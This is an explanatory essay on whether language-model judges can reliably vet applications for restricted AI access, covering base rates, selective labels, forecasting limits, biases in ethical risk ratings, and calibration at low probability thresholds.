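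A flag still raises the chance of misuse about eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer could therefore escalate the flagged applications, so that its staff look closely at 5% of applications instead of all of them. But a reviewer who only rereads the same file will know little more than the judge model did. Escalation helps if the reviewer collects new information, such as by calling one of the hospitals.

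For half the flags to be correct, with the judge still catching nine of the ten misusers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. The base rate matters just as much. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were misusers instead of ten, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the judge in the table is right about 95% of applicants, while a judge that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9%.

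### What the records leave out

To estimate the base rate or grade a judge model's forecasts, a developer can look at what past applicants did with their access, but only for those it approved. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which named this difficulty, explains it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to return only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that one wants to improve.

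If reviewers had always refused firms less than a year old, the developer would have no outcomes for such firms and couldn't tell whether the rule had stopped attackers or only harmless start-ups. It also couldn't use the old records to test a new judge model that would approve some of these firms. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that learning only from accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one. In its example, every accepted case has the same feature and the same outcome, so the data contain nothing about the people turned away.

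*Hidden Tails* (2026) takes a more practical approach, calculating the range of severe risks consistent with the observed outcomes and identifying where more outcomes would narrow that range most for their cost. A lender can collect such outcomes by granting small loans to a few people it would normally refuse. An AI developer might do something similar with Defense Access, under close monitoring, but it would be reckless to try it with tools for attacking power grids.

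Even for approved applicants, the developer sees only the misuse it detects. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all found by its automated safeguards and investigators. A judge model trained on these accounts would learn the characteristics of misusers who were caught, while those who avoided detection would be labelled as legitimate users.

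Detection is also uneven. Anthropic's October rules let some organizations with an exemption from data retention keep it while using the cyber programme. Misuse by these organizations would probably be detected less often, so a model trained on records of detected misuse could rate similar organizations as safe.

There is even less public evidence about the most restricted systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one of these cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, Anthropic's strongest. That case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Good vetting could explain the lack of other cases involving Mythos, but so could a small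 number of users or undetected misuse.

### Whether a model predicts the right thing

A developer could ask a language model to build a risk model from its records of past applications. The language model would then have to detect that past decisions had shaped the recorded outcomes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models detect this in three other fields.

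One of their fields is child welfare. When someone reports a concern about a child, a hotline worker decides whether to open an investigation, and ought to know how likely harm is if nobody steps in. The records include children whose families were investigated, and perhaps helped, and children whose families got neither. If the help worked, the children who got it look low-risk in the data. A model trained on all the records will then tend to recommend against investigating similar children, even though they would benefit from help. The standard fix is to train only on the cases in which nobody stepped in.

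Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the task, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and asked for code. The healthcare version was about patients in a care programme, and the employment version was about jobseekers in a training scheme. They used seven versions of the prompt, ranging from no guidance to a full specification. They made 30 requests for each combination and collected 9,240 responses in total. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11 models, graded the responses and agreed with one of the authors on nearly all the code they both checked.

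The table shows the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity. Zhang and Coston tested the six older models in August 2026 and added the five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
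| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because that dataset is well known among researchers who study this problem. If so, the other two columns are a better guide to access requests, which have no well-known dataset.

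Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned that past decisions affected the outcomes but supplied code that ignored it. Most of those responses warned the reader, but a developer who read only the explanation might still assume that the model had dealt with the issue.

A model that judges access requests should predict the chance of misuse *if the developer approves*. The records would typically show no misuse by refused applicants, so a model trained on everyone would wrongly learn that the applicants whom reviewers refuse are harmless. Training only on approved applicants avoids this, but it depends on two assumptions that Zhang and Coston state for their own cases. The records must contain everything relevant that influenced the decisions, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because a reviewer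 may have refused a firm after an odd phone call that nobody wrote down, and a developer never approves organizations under sanctions.

The study tested models that write code, so its percentages don't apply to a judge model that reads one application and gives its opinion. But the same ambiguity arises when a judge is asked only how risky an applicant is, because it could answer with the chance of misuse, the damage that misuse would do, or the chance that a human reviewer would refuse access. This seems easy to fix, since a plain description of the setting was nearly always enough for the newer models in the study. A developer should state in the prompt which event to predict, over what period, and what decision the prediction will inform.

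Human oversight may not catch a badly chosen target. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular analysis choices, such as the outcome and comparison method. The analysts accepted 86% of those choices.

### Models are now good at forecasting public events

A judge model with the right target still has to forecast well. On public events, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI,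 breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which weakens the comparison. A second contest used new human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

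This is impressive, and it would be wrong to dismiss a judge model on the ground that language models can't forecast. But an application offers much less to work with than an election does. By design, about half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices, where a system can look up how often similar things happened before. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a crowd has already estimated the probability. Dominus (2026) recalculated the results in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market price it received with the question. There is no market on whether Ponte Velha will misuse Claude, and the base rate is unknown.

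Searching the web would also help less with applicants than with public events. Cassi's system can find this morning's polls, but a search for a nine-person firm in Porto returns a website, a register entry and perhaps a conference talk, and the firm controls some of those pages. Forecasting an applicant's behavior also differs from forecasting inflation because an applicant with something to hide is trying to defeat the forecast.

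An access decision also needs a *conditional* forecast, an estimate of what will happen if the developer approves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the kinds on which researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' skill extends. These questions are hard to score because no one can observe the outcome if the condition is never met. Refused applicants are hard to learn from for the same reason.

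### Individual people are much harder

Researchers have come closer to the access problem by asking language models to predict what particular people will say or do. They often give the model a person's earlier answers and have it respond as that person, which they call a *digital twin*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites accuracies of 0.83 to 0.86 on survey questions for twins built from interviews, compared with 0.74 for a model given only the person's demographics. The twins scored only 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to behaviour than opinion questions are.

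Much of this accuracy comes from knowing how people in general answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separated each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Across four public datasets, the models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in those deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model in all four.

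Inconsistent answers explain only part of the failure. About 2,000 participants had answered some questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and roughly 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. The model captured about 9% of that stable part. More background on each person helped only a little. In one dataset, the model explained 2.2% of the variation with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of a person's earlier surveys. A conventional regression explained 9.0% with those records, but it also had other people's answers to the same question.

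If 0.1% of applicants would misuse their access, a judge model could have a tiny average error by giving every applicant a risk close to that base rate. Its scores would not help the developer tell which applicants are more likely to misuse their access. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires does not prove that a model has captured the individual.

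There is some evidence that a text can reveal a good deal about its author. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions came close to or beat those from genetic data and expert assessment. However, applicants differ from those essay writers because they stand to gain access through what they submit, and they may have had a language model write the application.

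### How predictable lives are at all

Better models can't extract information that the data don't contain. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 measured this limit using a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth. Researchers received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each child up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models, and that the best were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the top scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

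Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A model with a single input usually scored within 0.01 of the elaborate one. The researchers used conventional machine learning and leave open whether newer methods would do better.

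Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. One girl's father died after the last survey that the models could use, and her schoolwork got much worse. A boy did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending school online from the basement and playing video games there. Other important facts could have been recorded in time, but no survey asked about them. Lundberg and colleagues call the resulting error *irreducible*, because no method can remove it without different information. Predictions about applicants for access are open to the same kind of error, for example when a tester quarrels with his employers months after applying.

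A Dutch contest tested language models more directly. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, had 147 researchers predict who would have a child within three years, using a detailed survey or government registers covering the whole population. They scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding true cases while avoiding false alarms. The best register model scored 0.59 and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76.

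The register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and wrongly picked out 9% of those who didn't. A judge model with the same accuracy would flag about 905 of the 10,000 applicants, and about six of those flags would be right. The assumption that the invented judge would catch 90% and wrongly flag only 5% was therefore generous.

The survey model did better largely because the survey included a question about whether people wanted children. Stated intentions alone gave a score of 0.64, and the best model did much worse without them. Applicants for access also state their intentions, but someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to lie.

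None of these outcomes is much like computer crime, and six years is a long time to look ahead. An attacker with a plan may act within days of approval, which leaves less time for chance events to change the outcome. The results on life outcomes therefore apply best to applicants who change their plans later. When an applicant already intends misuse, it is hard to predict mainly because the applicant hides that intent.

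### Watching what approved users do

After approval, the developer can look at what the user actually does, which is better evidence than a forecast. In the base-rate calculation, the judge model's flag was 18 times as common among misusers as among other applicants, so it raised the chance of misuse from 0.1% to 1.8%. Suppose Ponte Velha's account starts probing the servers of a bank that isn't a client. If such behaviour is 1,000 times as common among misusers, it raises the chance from 0.1% to about 50%. Because monitoring follows the account, it also doesn't matter much whether a founder, a former employee or a thief is using it.

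Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention so that the company can look for misuse. People review the automated flags by default, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant at any time. Feldman and colleagues point out that identity checks miss gradual misuse, which supports the same arrangement for biological tools. An approval under these conditions is easier to justify than a permanent one because the developer can correct a bad forecast.

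This reduces the user's privacy. Ponte Velha's prompts would contain details of weaknesses that its hospital clients haven't yet repaired, and the hospitals may not want a copy on anyone else's computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days, and expects this to put off some privacy-conscious users. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, some organizations with exemptions can use the programme with no retention. The developer has to rely more on the forecast made at the application stage for these organizations, because it will see less afterwards.

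Monitoring also produces false alarms. Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that Fable's safeguards interrupted routine work by legitimate security professionals. Because of the same base-rate problem, a developer that suspended every flagged account would punish mostly honest users. If a firm's application lists the systems that clients have authorized it to test, a reviewer can compare a suspicious session with the list.

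Delay is harder to fix. The attackers in the espionage campaign were already at work when they were detected by Anthropic, which then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Banning an account doesn't take back stolen data or a working exploit. Monitoring therefore protects best when an attacker needs many sessions to do serious harm. It protects least when one output is enough, so the developer then has to rely on the weak forecast, or withhold direct access and supply only results such as patches.

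Some misuse never appears in the logs. A Ponte Velha tester could develop an exploit against a hospital system on the authorized list, copy it to his own laptop, and use it a month later on another hospital that runs the same software.

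## Rating the ethical risk of a proposed use

An ethical-risk rating scores how harmful or objectionable the proposed use would be, assuming the application describes it truthfully. Of Ponte Velha's proposed uses, the hardest to rate would be finding a way into suspects' phones for its police client.

Researchers have tested language models' ratings of facial recognition products, privacy policies, security questionnaires and moral dilemmas, but apparently not of access requests. All the evidence on reliability therefore comes from other tasks.

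### Three applicants who each score five

A single score can mix the chance that a use leads to harm, the size of that harm, and the scorer's moral disapproval of the purpose. Consider three invented applicants:

- A licensed missile manufacturer wants to look for security holes in its own guidance software. It vets its staff and keeps the work on a network with no internet connection.
- A university vaccine laboratory wants help designing viral proteins. Its researchers mean well, but they all share one password.
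- A campaign for legalizing all drugs wants to protect its membership list from hackers. The campaign is lawful and widely disliked.

A scorer might rate them like this, from 0 to 10:

| Applicant | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Disapproval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile manufacturer | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Vaccine laboratory | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Drug campaign | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A judge model that reported only the average would make these applicants look equally risky. But the laboratory could fix most of its problem in a week by giving everyone a separate login. The manufacturer already has good controls, and the concern is how much harm a single failure would do. The campaign is hardly dangerous, and its score of five mostly reflects the scorer's bias against it.

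Multiplying chance by size gives 9 for the manufacturer, 48 for the laboratory and 6 for the campaign. Scores out of ten aren't probabilities, so these products give only a rough order. But they are closer to the approval rule set out earlier, which weighs the probability of misuse and the harm of a false approval against the harm of a false refusal, and doesn't include disapproval. A developer can still turn down work it considers wrong, and most people would want it to in some cases. It should do this through a published policy on missiles or phone hacking, which applicants can read and dispute. If disapproval is mixed into a risk score, even the developer's own reviewers may not notice it.

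Mixing the components can also count one fact twice. The laboratory's shared password already raises the forecast probability that someone will steal its access. If the password also raises the ethical-risk rating and the developer adds the two together, the total overstates the laboratory's risk. The prompt for an ethical rating should therefore instruct the judge model to exclude the risks of theft and deceit, which the forecast already covers.

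### Scoring against written rules

A judge model can score a use against written rules or by its own judgment. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) tried the first method with the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk classes. They had GPT-4 list 138 uses of facial recognition and analysis. In a second prompt, they told it to act as an experienced judge, describe a system for each use, classify the system under the Act, quote the relevant passage and explain its reasoning. GPT-4 classified 10 uses as prohibited, 66 as high-risk, and 62 as limited or low risk.

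Three compliance experts then checked each use, and the class that at least two of them chose counted as correct. By this standard, GPT-4 was right 94.5% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they gave their own. They also agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Herdel and colleagues suspect that some participants relied on the label they were shown. To catch careless participants, they had included a prohibited use with a false "low risk" label, but anyone who missed it could stay in the study by passing the other two attention checks. They had also recruited nine of the 13 experts through Prolific, an online survey platform, by looking for people in legal roles who regularly used AI. The 94.5% therefore shows that people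 with some legal background seldom objected to GPT-4's answer once they had read it. Experts who hadn't seen the answer first might have disagreed with it more often.

When the experts objected, they often gave reasons that did not come from the Act. GPT-4 had put identity checks by banks in the lowest class, and the objectors cited a "high chance for fraud", which concerns probability. For robots that recognize people to avoid hitting them, they cited the danger to human lives, which concerns the size of the harm. The experts disagreed most about police identifying suspects in recorded video. Two wanted to prohibit it because it could violate privacy rights, and the third wanted to move it down to the lowest class because the police need evidence. GPT-4 had classed it as high risk because the Act's ban covered only identification in real time, so its rating arguably followed the Act more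 closely than the experts' did.

When there are written rules, whoever writes them makes the ethical judgment. In this case, legislators had already decided how much it matters whether identification happens live. Applicants benefit because they can look up the rule beforehand.

The wording of the rules also matters. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University used a model to score about 1,200 statements from students applying to a summer research programme. The model gave each statement up to three points on each of six criteria, such as initiative and problem solving. The old scoring guide asked for qualities like "contagious enthusiasm", and the model did much better once the guide described things a reader can point to, such as the student having applied for opportunities through a competitive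 process. The model also had to quote the passage behind each score and give arguments for and against. The programme's coordinator could then check the scores without rereading every statement, and finished the review in about four hours.

This comes closest to comparing impressionistic and rule-based scoring on the same task, although Aggarwal and colleagues compared them informally, without a formal check against human scores. They also measured merit rather than danger, but the lesson carries over easily. A judge model will probably struggle to score whether Ponte Velha "acts responsibly", but it can more easily score whether the firm names the systems it will test and attaches written permission from their owners.

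### Letting the model choose the standard

Letting a model judge without fixed rules is attractive because nobody can write a rule for every use. In *Fair balancing?* (2024), Freiberger and Buchmann asked GPT-3.5 to choose its own ethical criteria for a web shop's privacy policy and score the policy on each from 1 to 5. They ran 168 prompts on each of 55 German policies, for a total of 9,240 runs. The prompts differed in the role the model was given, the ethical theory, the user's interests and the wording.

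GPT-3.5 produced 1,116 distinct criteria, many of them synonyms, although a single answer used only about five. Freiberger and Buchmann judged that the scores varied too much between runs to be reliable. Changing the role had the largest effect, so a shop's score depended partly on whether the prompt cast the model as, say, a consumer advocate or a chief executive. When the prompt didn't specify an ethical standard, GPT-3.5 mostly applied rules from data protection law.

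GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models may well give more consistent ratings. But a better model wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If the judge picks new criteria for each application, a 3 may not measure the same thing for different applicants.

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, tested open scoring on deciding how far to trust an outside company, a task closer to access requests. They wrote a fictional business partner's answers to 18 questions about its security, such as whether it keeps an inventory of its software. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 50 professionals rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10. The only guidance was to use their expertise.

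The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's 3.60. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81, so models and people largely agreed on which answers were more worrying. But a company that followed up every answer rated above 2.5 would follow up all 18 using the people's averages and only four using the models'. The models also differed among themselves, from an average of 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5. A developer therefore can't apply a threshold that worked for its human reviewers, or for last year's model, to a new judge. Turning such scores into probabilities takes a separate step.

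The models rated the risk lower than the professionals did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the partner is fictional and will never suffer a breach, so there is no outcome against which to check either set of ratings. The partner's answers were mostly reassuring, and the professionals may have discounted them while the models took them at face value. A forecaster should be sceptical of an applicant's claims, but an ethical-risk rating assumes that the description is accurate, so taking the answers at face value would be correct for that purpose.

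### One application, several scores

An applicant could reasonably complain if submitting the same form twice produced two different results. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times and found its ratings consistent, but they analyzed the average of the five runs. A real applicant would get one run unless the developer paid for more, which would be cheap. Purdue spent $25 to score all 1,200 statements with GPT-5.2. Five runs would have cost about $125, and the coordinator could have looked first at the statements whose scores varied between runs.

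Aggarwal and colleagues at Purdue scored the statements with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and measured the gap between each statement's highest and lowest totals out of 18. The average gap was about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more, and four points or more for those it scored below 10. GPT-4o tended to give weak statements higher scores, which explains some of this difference. Sorting by GPT-5.2's scores may also exaggerate the pattern, since the gap will tend to be widest where that model scores unusually low.

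Still, a student with a weak statement could gain or lose four points because the university had changed models. The equivalent access request is an application with vague or missing evidence, where a developer most needs the score to be right. Aggarwal and colleagues also had to revisit their worked examples whenever the model version changed. A developer that upgrades its judge model should rescore a sample of old applications before relying on the new scores.

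Trivial changes to the prompt can also affect a model's judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models made different moral judgments when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views don't hold, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

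### Doing nothing and saying no

Some wording effects are systematic. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave four models and 285 Americans the same realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing, than the people did. In a second study with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas so that the same act was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no". Most of the models, with the exception of GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, while people didn't.

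Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The researchers found them in the version of Llama 3.1 tuned as a chatbot, but not in the model before tuning. Maier attributed the biases to training on what the company and its users considered good behaviour (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

Omission bias would make a judge model stricter with new applicants than with existing users on identical evidence. Doing nothing leaves Ponte Velha without access when it first applies, but lets it keep its access when the grant comes up for review a year later. A bias towards answering "no" would be just as arbitrary, because the model would tend to refuse a use when asked "Should we approve this use?" and to approve it when asked "Is this use objectionable?"

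Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a test for omission bias that a developer could copy. In one of its 218 pairs of dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend do it?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the question is "Will you stop your friend?" Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so someone who gives both answers is expressing a preference for not intervening, whatever happens to the deer.

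Across eight models, the share of pairs with a double "no" ranged from 6% to 55%. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, for example, the rate was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one. The researchers chose the 218 pairs to be difficult, keeping only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different ethical theories took opposite sides. The average rate was 30% on these pairs and 17% on random pairs from the wider pool, so models may also show less of the bias on ordinary access requests.

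This inconsistency is hard to fix with a better prompt. Telling the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to think step by step cut its double "no" answers from 55% to 10%, but its double "yes" answers, which are equally inconsistent, rose from 1% to 23%. Asking the same model for a tentative answer and then for the best case against it, which many people would consider good practice, made things worse, with 81% double "no" answers.

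Newer models can still have these problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with different amounts of reasoning, to identify what biases their answers. A model might favor the word "no", whichever option comes last, or affirming whatever the question proposes. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which the word itself accounted for 0.70 and the order of the options for 0.21.

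GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased when Huang only flipped the question, with a measured bias of 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal. A developer that tested its judge only by asking the question both ways would have missed this. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and extra reasoning reduced some biases but not others.

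The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model only slightly favored one answer, and mostly vanished where it strongly favored one. So the phrasing of a question would rarely change the model's judgment of a request to write ransomware, but it could easily change its judgment of the request about suspects' phones.

Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had a second model record which option they had chosen. These answers matched the models' graded ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87, and recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. A developer could likewise have the judge model write its assessment in prose and a separate model assign it to a category. About 1 to 2% of Huang's free-text answers did not clearly commit to an option, and in an access programme such answers would be natural cases to escalate.

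### When the experts disagree

Herdel and colleagues compared models' judgments with those of human professionals, as did Pinto and colleagues. This is a sensible starting point because nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question, and experts would otherwise make the decision. Aggarwal and colleagues rightly ask whether a model with human checking is at least as fair and consistent as the human process it replaces.

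Experts often disagree. In the security questionnaire, the professionals' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, larger than the 1.66-point gap between people and models. Senior staff averaged 3.87 and the rest 3.12. ChatGPT 5, at 2.92, was clearly below the senior group but statistically indistinguishable from the others, so whether it "agreed with humans" depends on which group it is compared with. Only 21 of the 50 professionals worked in information security, five of them in risk management.

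Research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, are still inconsistent after decades of practice. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, report that boards interpret the same regulations differently, and that some studies go to a full board while very similar ones are exempt. They cite an early test in which four general models each spotted several ethical issues in seven case studies but also missed important ones. They propose training a model on a single board's past decisions and local policies, using it for first checks, and leaving final decisions to people. They call for pilot studies to test whether this works.

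An AI developer could train a judge model on its own past decisions in the same way. The judge would then be more consistent with those decisions, but it would also repeat the mistakes in them. If earlier reviewers had marked down the drug campaign because they disliked it, the model would learn to do the same.

Huang suggests evaluating a judge model by its coherence instead, that is, whether it gives the same answer to equivalent questions. This needs no experts, and a developer can test it before any real applications arrive. But a model that refused every applicant would be perfectly coherent, so passing the test is only weak evidence of good judgment, though failing it is a good reason to reject a model.

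It is also unclear whether a judge should be free of bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some mental shortcuts serve people well, so anyone who removes them from a model has to choose which to keep. A developer might want a judge that leans towards refusal when someone asks for tools to test power grids. It would be better to get that caution by setting a low limit on the risk the judge can approve. That limit would apply equally to new requests and renewals, whereas omission bias would make the judge less cautious about every firm that already had access.

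The dispute is easier to resolve once the components of the score are separate. The best standard for the chance of harm is what actually happens, as far as the developer can observe it. Technical experts are the natural authority on the size of the harm, and they can often trace a disagreement to a fact, such as how many hospitals run the vulnerable software. No one has comparable expertise on whether helping a missile manufacturer is wrong, so the people responsible for the developer's policy have to decide that and write it down. The test of the judge model is then whether it applies what they wrote.

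A developer that compares its judge with experts should have several of them rate the same requests without seeing the model's score or each other's. It can then check whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ among themselves. It should also keep the individual ratings. If three of five reviewers would let Ponte Velha work on suspects' phones, a majority label records only an approval, and a judge model trained on that label gets no information about the two objections.

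## Whether the model's probabilities can be trusted

Suppose a judge model gives Ponte Velha Security a 3% chance of misusing its access. Comparing that figure with the developer's threshold only makes sense if about three in every hundred applicants with this score misuse their access. No one seems to have tested this on access requests. All the evidence on accuracy comes from other tasks, such as census records, exam questions, football matches and toxin screening.

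### Calibration and ranking

A judge's scores are *calibrated* if, for every value *r* that it gives,

P(misuse | score = *r*) = *r*.

Ranking ability is separate and depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen misuser has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest applicant, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

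In the table, four invented judges score the same 1,000 applicants, ten of whom will misuse their access.

| Judge | Scores | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alarmist | 60% for the misusers, 40% for everyone else | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Sorting | 9% for a group of 100 that includes nine misusers, 0.11% for the other 900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0092 |
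| Trusting | 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated but can't tell applicants apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in models that always state their average accuracy as their confidence. The alarmist judge gives every misuser a higher risk than every honest applicant, but a developer that refused everyone rated above 10% would refuse all 1,000 applicants.

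*Expected calibration error* groups the cases into bands by score. It takes the gap in each band between the average score and the share of misusers, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its band. For the alarmist judge this is

(10/1,000) × |0.60 − 1| + (990/1,000) × |0.40 − 0| = 0.40.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. For the same judge it is

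[10 × (0.60 − 1)² + 990 × (0.40 − 0)²] / 1,000 = 0.16.

Lower is better for both. The Brier score also improves when a judge separates the cases, so the sorting judge scores slightly better than the constant one.

Real models can resemble the alarmist judge. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Still, it tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it went on to solve (AUROC 0.71). It solved 24% of the problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the rest.

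The model was forecasting its own success, and choosing problems that it judged promising probably made its overconfidence worse. A model like this would still help staff decide which applications to read first, but its percentages would be no use for deciding whom to refuse.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

The approval rule from the start can also be written in terms of the value of proper use, *B*, and the cost of misuse, *H*. With *p* again the probability of misuse, approving is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H* on average, so the developer should refuse when

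*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a year of access is worth €50,000 to Ponte Velha and its clients, and an attack using it would do €50 million of damage. *H* is then a thousand times *B*, and the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

At this threshold, small errors are expensive. If the true probability is 0.5% and the judge gives 0.05%, the developer approves an application it should refuse, at an average loss of about €200,000. A judge that made this mistake on every application would have an expected calibration error of only 0.0045, which looks excellent.

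The Brier score has the same weakness. In the table, the sorting judge places nine of the ten misusers in a group containing a tenth of the applications, and the trusting judge finds none of them, yet their scores are nearly the same, at 0.0092 and 0.0100. A logarithmic score works better here. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes receive a heavy penalty. The sorting judge scores 0.038, the constant judge scores 0.056, and the trusting judge's penalty is infinite.

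Commercial tests have begun to reward calibration, but mostly not at low probabilities. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its ranking of *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of options and attach a probability to each. Clef got 36% of a set of documents entirely right and Celeris got 24%. They tied on the firm's score because Celeris had the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.27.

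That score averages the benefit of acting on a model's answer over every possible threshold. A judge that is correctly 99% sure an applicant is honest gets 99.995 points out of 100, and one that is 99.99% sure gets almost 100. If the developer accepts at most a 0.1% chance that an applicant is dishonest, it should refuse the first applicant and approve the second.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports one small test of extreme scores, in which the decision model Jev sorted customer messages into 77 categories. When Jev gave its answer a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time. The source is a software company's blog post about an easier kind of question, but the 2.5% error rate for these answers is 25 times the rate that the access threshold allows.

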